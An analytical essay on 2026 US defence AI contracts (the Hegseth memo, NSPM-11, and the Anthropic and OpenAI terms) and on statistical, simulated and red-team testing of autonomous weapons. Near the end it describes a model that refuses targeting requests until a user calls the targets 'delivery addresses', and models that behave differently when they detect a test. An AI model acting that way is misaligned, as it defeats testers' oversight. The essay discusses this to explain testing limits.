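The policy comes from an AI strategy memo that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued on 9 January (Department of War, 2026). He gave the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment 180 days, until 8 July, to put standard "any lawful use" language into every department contract for AI services. This language lets the government use an AI system for any purpose the law allows, so the supplier cannot add its own restrictions. Hegseth also wrote that the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". A usage policy sets out what an AI company's customers may not do with its models.

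The clause removes only use limits that a supplier imposes, so the department's own rules stay in place. The Army can still specify a capability ceiling when it buys a product, and the department still has to follow Directive 3000.09. Defense One (2026) interprets the clause as meaning that any use of AI need only meet the legal standard for force in general, which goes further than the memo's wording. But Hegseth also ordered officials to bring all existing AI policy guidance into line with the memo, and to set up a "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive requirements not set by statute. Directive 3000.09 is one such requirement, though the memo never mentions it.

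It is unclear whether "usage policy constraints" means only the written policy or also the training and filters that make a model refuse a request. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches government procurement law at George Washington University, writes in *Military AI Policy by Contract* (2026) that the phrase can reasonably cover both. On her reading, the department would avoid a model that declines lawful targeting requests even if nothing in the contract forbids such requests.

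Hegseth's main reason was speed. He wrote that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning that models may not behave quite as people intend. He also wants the department to have the latest models within 30 days of their public release, so a limit a company negotiates for one model would soon need to cover its successors.

The General Services Administration has proposed a similar rule for civilian agencies, in a contract clause that was still a draft in March 2026. According to Tillipman, the clause would also prohibit an AI system from refusing to produce data or analyses because of the supplier's "discretionary policies". A supplier that wrote no restrictions into the contract could still breach the clause by delivering a model it had trained to decline certain lawful requests.

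### The contract provisions of NSPM-11

The White House went further in June with NSPM-11, the memorandum that also ordered the update of Directive 3000.09. Section 2(c) requires agencies to use "contractual clauses or other means" to ensure that no company can, without the government's knowledge and approval, block, disable, degrade or materially modify an AI system that troops depend on.

This provision sets a capability ceiling on the supplier, which must be unable to switch a model off. A promise never to do so would not be enough. A supplier can usually block a customer's account if it runs the model on its own servers, but it cannot if it hands over a frozen copy for government computers. The provision would also help testers, because a supplier could not quietly change a model after they had examined it.

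Section 3(b) requires agencies to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policies, including contracts on which the company is only a subcontractor. Agency heads may grant exceptions of up to a year, for example for urgent operations or testing. They must report each exception to two White House advisers within 30 days, but the section does not require them to tell Congress.

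The memorandum does not explain what counts as a pattern. Asking for a limit in one negotiation presumably does not, but asking in every negotiation might. In *National security memorandum aims to accelerate deployment of AI and streamline procurement* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring expects the memorandum's policies to become contract requirements, so suppliers may learn what counts from the clauses agencies draft. Fudan University cites an analysis by the Council on Foreign Relations that traces section 2(c) to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

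### The limits that Anthropic wanted to keep

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had limits well before the Hegseth memo. US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. The company's usage policy for defence work allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

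In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a platform that gives Pentagon staff access to commercial models. The department asked Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, then spent three months exchanging emails and draft clauses with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Michael's post gives him a say in the senior review of autonomous weapons.

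Anthropic does not appear to have published the clause it proposed, and the available descriptions of its limit on weapons differ:

- **Published by Anthropic.** Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, defines fully autonomous weapons as ones that remove people from the loop "entirely" and automate both the choice of targets and the attack.
- **In the court record.** The judge refers to "lethal autonomous warfare" without defining it.
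- **Reported from an unnamed source.** In Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic’s Pentagon Talks Snag on AI Surveillance, Weapons* (2026), the limit covers using Claude to develop weapons that the military can deploy without a human involved.
- **Reported from several unnamed sources.** In The Decoder's *Anthropic still won't give the Pentagon unrestricted access to its AI models* (2026), it covers autonomous weapons control "without adequate human oversight".

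A ban on development would stop an engineer from using Claude to write guidance software for an autonomous missile, but a ban on powering the weapon might allow that, as long as Claude was not on board or giving the orders.

Michael told Amodei that the guardrails were "just not workable", according to The Next Web's *The emails that broke Anthropic and the Pentagon apart* (2026). He also rejected Amodei's distinction between defensive and offensive weapons, writing that no such distinction existed "in our world". His claim is hard to reconcile with Directive 3000.09, which exempts certain defensive weapons from the senior review.

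Shortly before the talks collapsed, the department sent what officials called a final offer. In Axios' *Anthropic says Pentagon's "final offer" is unacceptable* (2026), Anthropic objects that the compromise came with legal wording that would let the department disregard the safeguards "at will". Outsiders cannot check this without the draft. The remaining gap may have been small. In a 4 March email included in the court record, Michael told Amodei, "I think we are very close here." By then the department had formally excluded Anthropic as a "supply chain risk", a decision the court ruled unlawful in August.

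### What OpenAI signed

OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified work within hours of the break with Anthropic. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three "red lines": mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons systems, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scoring.

The contract language on the same page is narrower than the red line on weapons. The department may use the system "for all lawful purposes", but not to "independently direct autonomous weapons" where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The system also may not take over other high-stakes decisions where those rules require a person's approval. The contract cites Directive 3000.09 as requiring rigorous testing before the department deploys AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous systems.

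Public criticism centred on surveillance, and on 2 March OpenAI published additional wording. Under this wording, the department may not "intentionally" use the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, including by tracking them with commercially purchased personal data. Intelligence agencies within the department, such as the National Security Agency, would need a new agreement to use the service. A day later the two sides had agreed on the changes but not formally signed them, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The published amendments did not change the weapons clause.

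Tillipman points out that the word "intentionally" narrows the ban. Suppose an analyst asks the model to map a foreign suspect's contacts, and the answer includes profiles of 300 Americans. The department could say it had not intended to monitor them. The contract would need either a definition of domestic surveillance that covered such incidental profiles or a procedure for handling them.

Besides these clauses, OpenAI says it relies on running the models only from the cloud, controlling its own safety software and having security-cleared staff involved. It describes these protections as part of the agreement but has not published the terms that secure them.

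### Google, xAI and other suppliers

Four companies signed agreements with the Pentagon in July 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's xAI. Neither Google nor xAI appears to have published its terms, so what follows relies on press reports and officials' remarks.

By late February, Google, OpenAI and xAI had all agreed to let the military use their tools in any "lawful" scenario, according to Michigan Public's *Hegseth threatens to cancel Anthropic's $200 million contract over "woke AI" concerns* (2026). But an official quoted by The Decoder said that one of the three had accepted the terms and that the other two were showing more flexibility than Anthropic.

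Jeremy Lewin, a senior US foreign-assistance official, gave the most detail about xAI. He wrote that xAI and OpenAI had both accepted contracts that cite existing legal authorities and include agreed safety mechanisms, according to Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department to deploy its AI models*. He called this the same compromise that Anthropic had rejected. Even if he is right, xAI's and OpenAI's safety mechanisms could differ a great deal.

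Michael said he wanted to give every company "the same exact terms" because he needed redundancy, according to Fortune (2026). In early March the Pentagon was still trying to bring Google's models into classified settings, so it is uncertain whether Google's reported acceptance of lawful use applied unchanged to classified work or came with exceptions like OpenAI's.

### One drone attack under each set of terms

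Suppose the Army has 20 armed drones over a valley. A language model on a server reads their reports, picks enemy vehicles to attack and assigns a drone to each. An operator watches a map and can call off any attack, but does not approve each one before the drones strike.

If officials treat the model and the drones as one system, that system is an operator-supervised autonomous weapon under Directive 3000.09. It needs the senior review because it is hunting vehicles instead of defending a base or a ship. In this hypothetical, officials have approved it and lawyers consider it lawful.

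| Terms | What is public | Could the department use the model this way? |
|---|---|---|
| Any-lawful-use clause with no exceptions | The policy, in the Hegseth memo | Yes |
| Anthropic's limit, as Amodei defines it | A description, but no contract text | Unclear, because an operator is still supervising |
| Anthropic's limit, as Bloomberg Law reports it | One unnamed source's account | Probably, because a human is involved |
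| OpenAI's agreement | An extract from the contract | Probably, unless OpenAI's software blocks it |
| xAI's agreement | Officials' remarks and press reports | Probably, if its terms match OpenAI's |
| Google's agreement | Press reports | Yes, if it contains no exceptions |

Anthropic's limit is less strict in this case than the dispute might suggest. The model selects the targets and starts the attacks, which fits the second half of Amodei's definition. But the operator has not left the loop "entirely", and Amodei supports partially autonomous weapons like those in use in Ukraine. Anthropic could argue that one person watching 20 drones has no real control over them, and the Pentagon could reply that the abort button works. The parties could avoid this argument by stating in the contract that the model may not assign a target to a weapon until a person has approved that target.

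Under OpenAI's clause, the department could justify the attack in two ways. It could say that the model is not directing the drones "independently" because an operator is supervising, or that nothing requires human control in this case. Directive 3000.09 calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" but does not require a person to approve each strike, so the ban may never apply once the officials have accepted the design.

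OpenAI says its cloud-only arrangement rules out fully autonomous weapons, because these would need a model on the device itself. That is reasonable for a drone that has to keep fighting after the enemy jams its radio. But the model in this example runs on a server and can direct the attack for as long as the drones receive its orders. OpenAI's filters might still block the task, in which case they would limit the Army more than the published clause does.

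### When the buyer can rewrite the rule

OpenAI's ban depends on laws, regulations and department policy, which are not equally hard to change. Congress has to pass a new law to change an existing one, and agencies usually have to follow a formal procedure to change a regulation. The department can change its own policy with an official's signature.

If a department policy requires an operator to approve every drone strike in a particular region, OpenAI's model may not assign targets there by itself. If the department withdraws the policy, the model may then assign targets by itself unless a law or regulation prohibits it. Nobody has to amend the contract, and nothing in the published extract requires the department to notify OpenAI.

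The clause still means that a commander who ignores the policy while it is in force also puts the department in breach of contract, and OpenAI says it could then terminate the agreement. The limit can also tighten without renegotiation. If Congress required a person to approve every target, OpenAI's ban would cover the drone attack from the day the law took effect.

OpenAI says the contract refers to the relevant laws and policies "as they exist today", so its models must stay within current standards even if the department later relaxes them. The published wording only partly supports this. The sentence on testing cites the version of Directive 3000.09 dated 25 January 2023, but the sentence on human control refers to "law, regulation, or Department policy" without a date, which would ordinarily mean whatever is in force when the department uses the system. The amendment on surveillance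 likewise refers to "applicable laws". Another part of the contract may freeze all these references, but as Tillipman notes, the public cannot judge how a freeze would work without the full agreement.

Even a complete freeze would not stop the drone attack, because it would preserve the 2023 directive, which lets officials approve autonomous weapons and lets the deputy secretary waive the review of those weapons in urgent cases. The main benefit of a freeze would be to keep the testing and approval rules in OpenAI's contract if the department later dropped them. The update ordered under NSPM-11 could test whether the contract keeps those rules.

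### Who should set the limits?

The Pentagon's case is about democratic authority and time. Voters can remove a president or a member of Congress, but they have no say over who runs an AI company. Commanders answer under military law for their decisions, which they often base on secret intelligence that a supplier never sees. Hegseth told Anthropic in February that the department had other vendors who "would never hold any veto power" over it.

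Michael says that at a meeting on 4 December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told him the department would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. Albergotti (2026), in *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*, reports that Michael had asked about hypersonic missiles heading for the United States and that Amodei's answer outraged him. A government with minutes to respond could not sensibly wait for a supplier's permission. A headquarters that used four companies' models would also have to remember four sets of restrictions during a battle. Thayer (2026), in *In Claude We Trust?*, argues on constitutional grounds that deciding the terms of war is a job for the federal government, including Congress.

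The missile example is a good reason to settle exceptions in advance, such as allowing any use in missile defence, but a weaker reason to remove every limit. The word "veto" also exaggerates what Anthropic could do. The US District Court for the Northern District of California found it undisputed that the company could not see how the department used Claude, and could not alter or shut down a model once the department had deployed it. Anthropic's usage policy was only a contractual promise. The blogger thezvi argues in *A Tale of Three Contracts* that such restrictions are entirely ordinary in defence deals.

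Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department does not want to use AI for autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Security Management. If so, Anthropic's limit would have had little effect on the department in the short term. The department could still reasonably worry that it would have to argue during a war about whether a supervising operator counts as human involvement.

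Anthropic makes a different argument for each of its limits. On surveillance, Amodei argues that the law has not caught up with the technology. The government can buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record may reveal little, but AI can combine them into a picture of a person's whole life, and do so for millions of people. Where this is legal, an any-lawful-use clause does not protect against it.

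Amodei argues that today's most advanced models are not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. He says such weapons may prove critical to national defence, and he does not reject them on principle. Anthropic offered to work with the department to make its models more reliable, but he says the department did not accept. A model's developer knows things about it that a buyer may not. In an email of 15 January, Amodei told Michael that the proposed limits came from the company's understanding of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes".

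His public statement gives no error rates, and it describes the models of February 2026. Anthropic announced a newer one, Mythos, in April. A limit based on reliability should specify what evidence would lift it, such as a maximum rate of wrong targets in agreed trials. Otherwise the company decides when its model is good enough, even though the department also tests each new version of Claude before using it. The argument against mass surveillance does not have this weakness, because a more reliable model would only make it more effective.

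OpenAI accepts the government's legal standard and also relies on technical safeguards. A filter can block a forbidden request as it arrives, whereas a contract usually helps only after someone has broken it. OpenAI can also monitor for misuse on servers it runs, which Anthropic could not do. Because the contract defers to existing law, the Pentagon could sign it without appearing to give a company power over military decisions. OpenAI asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every AI company.

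However, the Pentagon has asked for models without such constraints. Tillipman asks which part of the agreement prevails if OpenAI's software blocks a lawful use. She quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as telling staff he hoped good models would keep the government willing to work with the company "even if our safety stack annoys them". The safeguard therefore seems to depend on OpenAI's bargaining position.

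Section 2(c) of NSPM-11 adds to the problem. A company that controls the servers and filters can prevent use, and the White House wants no supplier to have that ability without approval. The department may consider its signature on the agreement to be approval. If it does not, OpenAI may have to hand over control of the safeguards it presents as its main advantage over Anthropic. Anthropic's arrangement, in which the supplier cannot touch a deployed model, fits section 2(c) better.

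Tillipman thinks Congress and the courts should decide questions about surveillance and lethal targeting, rather than companies and officials through contracts. A contract binds only the parties that sign it, and they can negotiate it in private and amend it in a few days. Altman admitted that OpenAI's deal was "rushed", and the surveillance amendments followed a public backlash, not a formal review. Competition weakens the limits further. Altman predicted that at least one competitor, probably xAI, would in effect tell the government, "We'll do whatever you want." If OpenAI refused to let its model run the drone attack, the Army could try another supplier.

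Her argument is convincing on surveillance, where the people affected are not parties to the contract and may never learn of it. It is less useful to a contracting officer who has to sign a contract before Congress acts. The judge in Anthropic's case also declined to decide who should set the limits. In the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, she called that a public policy question that was not for the court to answer, and said the department was free to choose another supplier.

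In an interview on 28 February, Amodei argued that Congress needs to set guardrails because the technology is outpacing the law (transcript in The Singju Post, 2026). A statute would apply no matter which company supplied the model, and the department could not withdraw it on its own. However, it would not necessarily be stricter. The Senate committee's draft for 2027 would require that operators be able to supervise an autonomous weapon and intervene, which the operator watching the 20 drones can already do.

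## Can testing show that a system stays within its limit?

Testing can show that a system rarely breaks its limit, but not that it is unable to. The first version of the invented munition contract required the munition to be "unable" to strike anything except a vehicle its operator had selected. The fuller version added a rate of no more than one wrong strike in 1,000 flights. A single strike on an unselected truck during a trial would show that the munition can break the limit. If it completed 1,000 flights without a wrong strike, that would be evidence that wrong strikes are rare in the conditions tested, but the munition might still be able to make one.

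### How many clean flights the army needs

Call the munition's true rate of wrong strikes p. Each flight has a chance of 1 − p of ending without a wrong strike, so the chance that n independent flights all do so is (1 − p)ⁿ. At the contract's 95 per cent confidence, that chance must be no more than 5 per cent for a munition with an unacceptable rate:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 1 − confidence

Taking logarithms turns this into n × ln(1 − p) ≤ ln(1 − confidence). Since ln(1 − p) is negative, dividing by it reverses the inequality:

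n ≥ ln(1 − confidence) / ln(1 − p)

To show with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than one flight in 1,000 leads to a wrong strike, the army needs 2,995 flights without one. This is ln(0.05) divided by ln(0.999), or −2.9957 divided by −0.0010005, which gives 2,994.2, rounded up to the next whole flight.

| Rate to be shown | Clean trials at 95% confidence | Clean trials at 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
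| Below 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 |
| Below 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| Below 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 |

Testing a limit ten times as strict takes about ten times as many trials. No number of trials is enough to show a rate of zero, because the formula then divides by ln(1), which is zero.

The test is hard on sellers too. A munition that makes a wrong strike once in 2,000 flights, half the rate the contract allows, has only a 22 per cent chance of completing 2,995 flights without one. To have a 95 per cent chance of passing, it would need a true rate of about one wrong strike in 58,000 flights. The army could instead allow one wrong strike in about 4,740 flights, but it has to choose that rule before testing starts. If it adds flights whenever a munition fails, a bad munition gets extra chances to pass.

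The invented army is buying only 4,000 munitions. At $4,500 each, the price in one of the Drone Dominance orders, they would cost $18 million. If every trial flight destroyed a munition, the trial would use up another $13.5 million worth.

Testing across the whole operating envelope requires many more flights. The envelope includes two kinds each of light, terrain, wind and vehicle, and four states of jamming (none, the radio link, satellite navigation, or both). That makes 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 4 = 64 combinations. Showing a rate below one in 1,000 in each of them would take 191,680 clean flights, or 48 times the whole order.

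The army could instead spread 2,995 flights across all 64 combinations, or about 47 for each. If all are clean, the overall rate is probably below one in 1,000 for that mix of conditions. But from 47 clean flights in windy villages at night, with both signals jammed, the army could conclude only that the rate there is probably below about one in 16. If the war moves to such villages, the overall figure no longer applies.

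Statistical planning can reduce the number of test flights. The Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, supports it in its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) as a way to get the most information from limited resources. For example, testers might assume that darkness raises the error rate by the same proportion in villages as in open country, and use data from one to estimate the effect in the other. Fewer flights are enough only if that assumption holds, and it can fail if, say, street lights confuse the camera. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* says comprehensive testing has become challenging for many systems with AI.

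### Results from recent military tests

The formula also assumes that the trials are independent, an assumption that is easy to break when software produces answers quickly. In 2025 the US Air Force ran the DASH experiments, in which AI tools and military staff solved the same planning problems. The Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* reports that in the second experiment two vendors each produced more than 6,000 solutions in an hour, but for only about 20 problems.

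Testing a tool with 6,000 solutions to 20 problems may give little more evidence than 20 trials, because a tool that misunderstands a problem can repeat the mistake in hundreds of solutions. Even a perfect result on 20 independent problems would show only that the tool's failure rate was probably below 14 per cent. But Major General Robert Claude, who described the experiment to Breaking Defense, said that not all the AI plans would work. The Air Force reported that one change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 per cent to more than 90 per cent, which suggests that many of the errors had a common cause. The higher figure is a prediction, because nobody had yet tested the changed software.

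The third experiment, in autumn 2025, produced a stronger result. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that 97 per cent of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48 per cent of the human planners'. The humans took about 19 minutes and the tools took less than one.

The human planners and the AI tools did not work under quite the same conditions. According to Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026), the Air Force deliberately gave its participants problems outside their normal training and put them under stress. They also worked with unclassified substitutes for their usual networks and data. The company behind the best tool had reformatted every spreadsheet and translated the written briefings for its software. The colonel in charge said that none of the tools was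 ready for operational use.

Neither account gives the number of plans behind the 97 per cent, so readers cannot calculate how certain that figure is. The experiment measured whether plans were good, not whether a tool stayed within a limit. To test a limit, the Air Force could have forbidden some action, such as routing aircraft over a neutral country, and counted the plans that included it.

Public reports on drone tests often contain even less. In spring 2026, US Africa Command tested CURTAIN CALL, a system that alerts an operator, who can then launch a "curtain" of defensive drones. DVIDS's *AFRICOM advances drone swarm defense system in second field test*, an official account, reports that the system tracked single and coordinated attacks and responded faster than before, but the command released no confirmed count of interceptions (DroneXL, 2026). Defense Daily's *Development Of Autonomous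 Targeting For Bumblebee Drone Progressing But Work To Do* reports that the July 2026 test of autonomous targeting for Bumblebee, a drone that rams other drones, also showed progress, but that operators and Army officials said the software was not ready for production. A buyer needs the number of attempts and failures to put either result into the formula.

### One right answer and sixteen

Better data on repeated trials come from a civilian test of general-purpose models. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The questions came in 136 groups of four close variants, and each model answered every question six times.

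The five best models were right 96 to 98 per cent of the time on a single try. The researchers then calculated how often a model would get all 16 answers right if asked each of the four variants in a group four times. On this stricter measure, the same five models averaged 85.8 per cent. Small differences between models also grew. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try and 29.4 points behind on the stricter measure, partly because it refused to answer some questions.

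Independence between trials also matters. GPT-6.2 Astra was right 97.8 per cent of the time on a single try. If its errors had been independent, it would have got all 16 answers right in about 70 per cent of groups, but it did so in 92.4 per cent. Its errors were concentrated on a few questions that it almost always got wrong, so asking it the same question four times revealed little more than asking once. An army could likewise gain false confidence from a munition that flew the same route past the same truck 2,995 times.

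Varying the questions revealed much more. In one group of four variants on spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, and 78 of the 108 answers to it were wrong. The other three variants produced 11 wrong answers out of 324. A tester who had used only those three would have estimated a failure rate of about 3 per cent and missed the variant that models got wrong 72 per cent of the time.

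These rates do not apply to a weapon, because Kelly and colleagues chose questions that at least one model had already got wrong, and the models were not built to recognise vehicles. But about 73 per cent of the wrong answers came from misreading an image, and partly hidden objects were a recurring cause. The same problem arises for a munition's software when a truck drives behind a barn.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

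A rare error can kill people when a system has enough chances to make it. This happened with the US Army's Patriot air-defence system during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. On 22 March, a Patriot missile destroyed a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew. On 2 April, two Patriot missiles hit a US Navy F/A-18C and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White (The Register, 2004).

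The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the secretary of defense, found that Patriot batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened their areas, eight of them successfully and the ninth probably so. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, and there were some 60 Patriot units. The board estimated that the units had millions of opportunities to observe a friendly aircraft, so even a very unlikely failure could lead to a shootdown. With two million opportunities, for example, an error rate of one in a million would produce two errors.

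Two shootdowns in 41,000 sorties is about one in 20,000. To show beforehand that the rate per sortie was lower than that, the Army would have needed about 60,000 error-free trials with friendly aircraft.

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry, describes how several safeguards failed together. Patriot's computer classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The criteria for such missiles were very broad because they covered many types from around the world, and the Tornado met them as it began its descent. The aircraft's transponder, which should have identified it as friendly, had a fault that the aircrew did not know about. The battery could have used a second identification code, but nobody had loaded it. Some of the battery's communications equipment was still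 on its way from the United States, so the Patriot crew had a poor picture of the airspace.

The operators had about one minute to decide, and they followed their rules of engagement. The inquiry found that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. But the Army had trained them to react quickly and trust the system.

More trials alone might not have prevented the shootdowns, because the Army sent Patriot to war with a known weakness. The Defense Science Board wrote that the identification system had already performed poorly in many training exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it.

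### What simulation adds

Simulation is the obvious way to get 191,680 flights. DOT&E considers live tests of every combat scenario infeasible, and another of its documents lists range safety, security, cost and logistics as constraints. A computer can simulate flights through thousands of villages overnight and repeat a near miss with the truck one metre to the left. It can also simulate scenes that would be dangerous to stage, such as a crowd running past the target.

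A large number of simulated flights can be misleading, because the formula accounts only for the error from running too few trials and not for any error from an unrealistic simulator. If the simulator draws trucks with sharper edges than they have in the real camera's images, a million flights will give a very precise estimate of how the munition performs in simulation, but its performance in real flights may be different.

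DOT&E therefore wants testers to compare a simulator's predictions with the results of physical tests. The invented army could use its simulator to predict the outcomes of 300 flights and then fly them. Wrong strikes would be too rare to compare, so it would use things it can measure on every flight, such as the munition's position error and its confidence score that the object is a truck. If the simulator predicts an average position error of 40 metres under jamming and the real flights give 120 metres, the army should not rely on the simulator's results for jamming.

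Even if the simulator's predictions match the results of 300 flights, those flights are too few to confirm a simulated failure rate of one in 1,000. The army therefore has to assume that a simulator that predicts ordinary flights well also predicts the rare ones that go wrong. Some simulators also leave out important conditions. In the third DASH experiment, according to Henley, the simulation could not fully include the weather, so staff announced airfield closures and delays themselves.

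### An enemy who adapts

All these estimates assume that trial conditions resemble conditions in use, and an enemy has a strong incentive to make them differ. Suppose the munition confuses the selected truck with another only when both carry striped netting, which happened once in 1,000 trial flights. An enemy who discovers this can put striped netting on every truck, raising the failure rate far above one in 1,000 even though the software has not changed.

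The Department of Defense requires, in Directive 3000.09, that testing give sufficient confidence that weapons will work against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". The department has struggled to create such conditions. In June 2025 the Defense Innovation Unit spent four days in Alaska testing long-range attack drones under jamming. Defense News (2025) reported that one drone repeatedly failed to find its target and crashed into a hill, and another flew past its target and caught fire. Both had improved by the end, but neither performed well under jamming.

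The jammers were not very realistic either. C4ISRNET (2025) reports that much of the equipment was more than 20 years old and designed for threats in Iraq and Afghanistan, and that it did not have the effect the testers hoped for. Modern systems can change frequency and avoid detection, so passing the test would have shown only that a drone could cope with old jammers. Tests like this are also hard to arrange in the United States, because jamming can disrupt civilian aircraft and nearby towns, and many military ranges lack the equipment. In the invented contract, 48 of the 64 combinations involve jamming.

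An army can partly make up for this by hiring people to act as the enemy. It could give them a copy of the munition, several weeks and a reward for every way they find to make it hit the wrong vehicle. This would show the army some of the munition's weaknesses and roughly how much effort each took to find, but it wouldn't give a failure rate. The real enemy may have more time and better ideas, and so may find weaknesses that the testers missed.

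### Showing that a system is unable

Hired attackers are also useful for testing whether a system has an ability its seller says it lacks. Suppose a seller has hidden a drone's autonomous mode behind one value in a settings file. Test flights with the normal settings will never reveal the mode, however many are made, but hired attackers who have the file and try different values may find it in an afternoon.

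General-purpose models are harder to check because users can word the same request in countless ways. A model might refuse 500 requests to choose a target and comply with the 501st, in which the user calls the targets "delivery addresses". Some models also behave differently when they detect a test. Giving testers the model's code, parameters and training methods improves their chances of finding an ability, but not finding it does not prove that the model lacks it.

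A mathematical proof can establish more than any number of trials, because it covers every input in a defined range. For example, a munition might use a tiny neural network to score objects by heat and size, each given as a number from 0 to 1. The network adds the two numbers, subtracts 1, replaces any negative result with 0, and doubles what is left to get the score. The munition attacks only if the score is above 0.9. If an object's heat reading is 0.4 or less, the sum is at most 1.4 and the score at most 0.8, so the munition cannot attack it, whatever its size.

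Real networks are much harder to check. Engineers can calculate upper and lower limits for each layer in the same way, but the limits usually get looser with each layer, until they are too wide to prove anything useful. An exact method has to consider whether each unit is active or inactive. The number of combinations doubles with every unit, so 50 units have more than a quadrillion. Verification programs can rule out many combinations at once, but checking a vision model with hundreds of millions of parameters still takes a great deal of computation.

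The larger problem is stating what to prove. A heat reading below 0.4 is a mathematical condition, but nobody has a complete mathematical description of "a bus" in terms of pixels. Engineers therefore usually prove something narrower, for example that changing each pixel of one photograph by up to 2 per cent cannot make the network classify the bus as a troop carrier. The proof does not apply to the same bus seen from behind or in snow. AI may make proofs easier to produce. It has already contributed to what Kelly and colleagues describe as formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, but that problem already had a precise mathematical statement.

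Proof works better for the ordinary code around a network. An engineer may be able to prove that the munition's program never arms the warhead after 30 minutes, whatever the camera sees. Trials cannot show this kind of inability. The guarantee still depends on the clock being right, the chip running the program as written, and no other part of the munition being able to set off the warhead.

### Does the operator judge or just approve?

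A limit that requires an operator to select each target depends on the operator as well as the machine. In a statement to the UN talks on autonomous weapons, the United States said that an operator who is "only reflexively pressing a button to approve strikes" exercises little judgement, if any (quoted in Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020, *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*).

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's advice. In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, students monitored a simulated flight, some with a computer aid that was usually but not always right. Those with the aid did worse than those without it. They missed events that the aid failed to point out, and they followed its wrong advice even when reliable instruments contradicted it. Military training does not necessarily prevent this. The Army had taught its Patriot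 crews to trust the software. According to an Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), years of concentrating on ballistic missiles had also weakened some of the skills the crews needed to track aircraft.

An army can test whether operators accept the software's recommendations too readily by comparing two groups. Both see the same images, including some wrong targets that testers have planted, but only one group sees the software's recommendations. If the operators without recommendations reject 90 per cent of the wrong targets and those with them reject 60 per cent, the software has made its operators worse at noticing its mistakes. Testers can also show different operators the same image but give them opposite recommendations. If most operators agree with whatever the software recommends, the image has little influence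 on their decisions.

Planted errors also have to be rare, because operators who expect one in ten targets to be wrong will check more carefully than they would in war. Under the trial formula, testers need 29 planted errors, all of them caught, to show with 95 per cent confidence that operators catch at least nine in ten wrong targets. If one target in 500 is wrong, operators have to check 14,500 targets, which takes about 80 hours at 20 seconds each. The result covers only the kinds of error that the testers thought of.

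It would be easier to survey the operators. DOT&E writes that surveys are often the only way to evaluate workload, fatigue and frustration. But surveys are much weaker evidence of judgement. During the third DASH experiment, operators' trust in the AI tools rose as they used them. One lieutenant told Henley that some outputs were "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point, which suggests that she was still checking them. But rising trust could also mean that operators were checking less, and only a test with planted errors would show which explanation is right.

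Speed makes the problem worse. Critics at a Washington hearing in September 2026 warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can authenticate (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Testers should therefore run the comparison at the pace the army expects in war, and then faster, to find the speed at which operators stop catching errors.

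For some weapons, the important decision is the commander's choice to launch. Testers could describe ten situations to a commander, such as a lost radio link or a second truck entering the area, and ask what the munition would do in each. A commander who gets four wrong would be deciding to launch with a poor understanding of the weapon, even if every later flight goes well.

### The comparison with human soldiers

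No army requires a soldier to complete 2,995 flawless trials before going on patrol, though people make many mistakes too. In the third DASH experiment, fewer than half of the human plans were viable. In Kelly and colleagues' exam, people answered about 91 per cent of the basic questions correctly, fewer than the best models did. If their errors were independent, they would get 16 right in a row only about 21 per cent of the time. *‘Let the AI do it’* (Stassis, 2026) quotes Frank Kendall, a former Air Force secretary, making the case for machines in those words in July 2026. If a munition makes fewer wrong strikes than a human crew, holding it back until it is nearly perfect could lead to more civilian deaths.

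This is a good argument against demanding an arbitrary failure rate, but it also means more testing is needed, because the army has to measure the munition and a crew in the same conditions to know whether the munition is better. The DASH figures cannot be used to make that comparison, because the human planners were working on unfamiliar problems with unfamiliar data.

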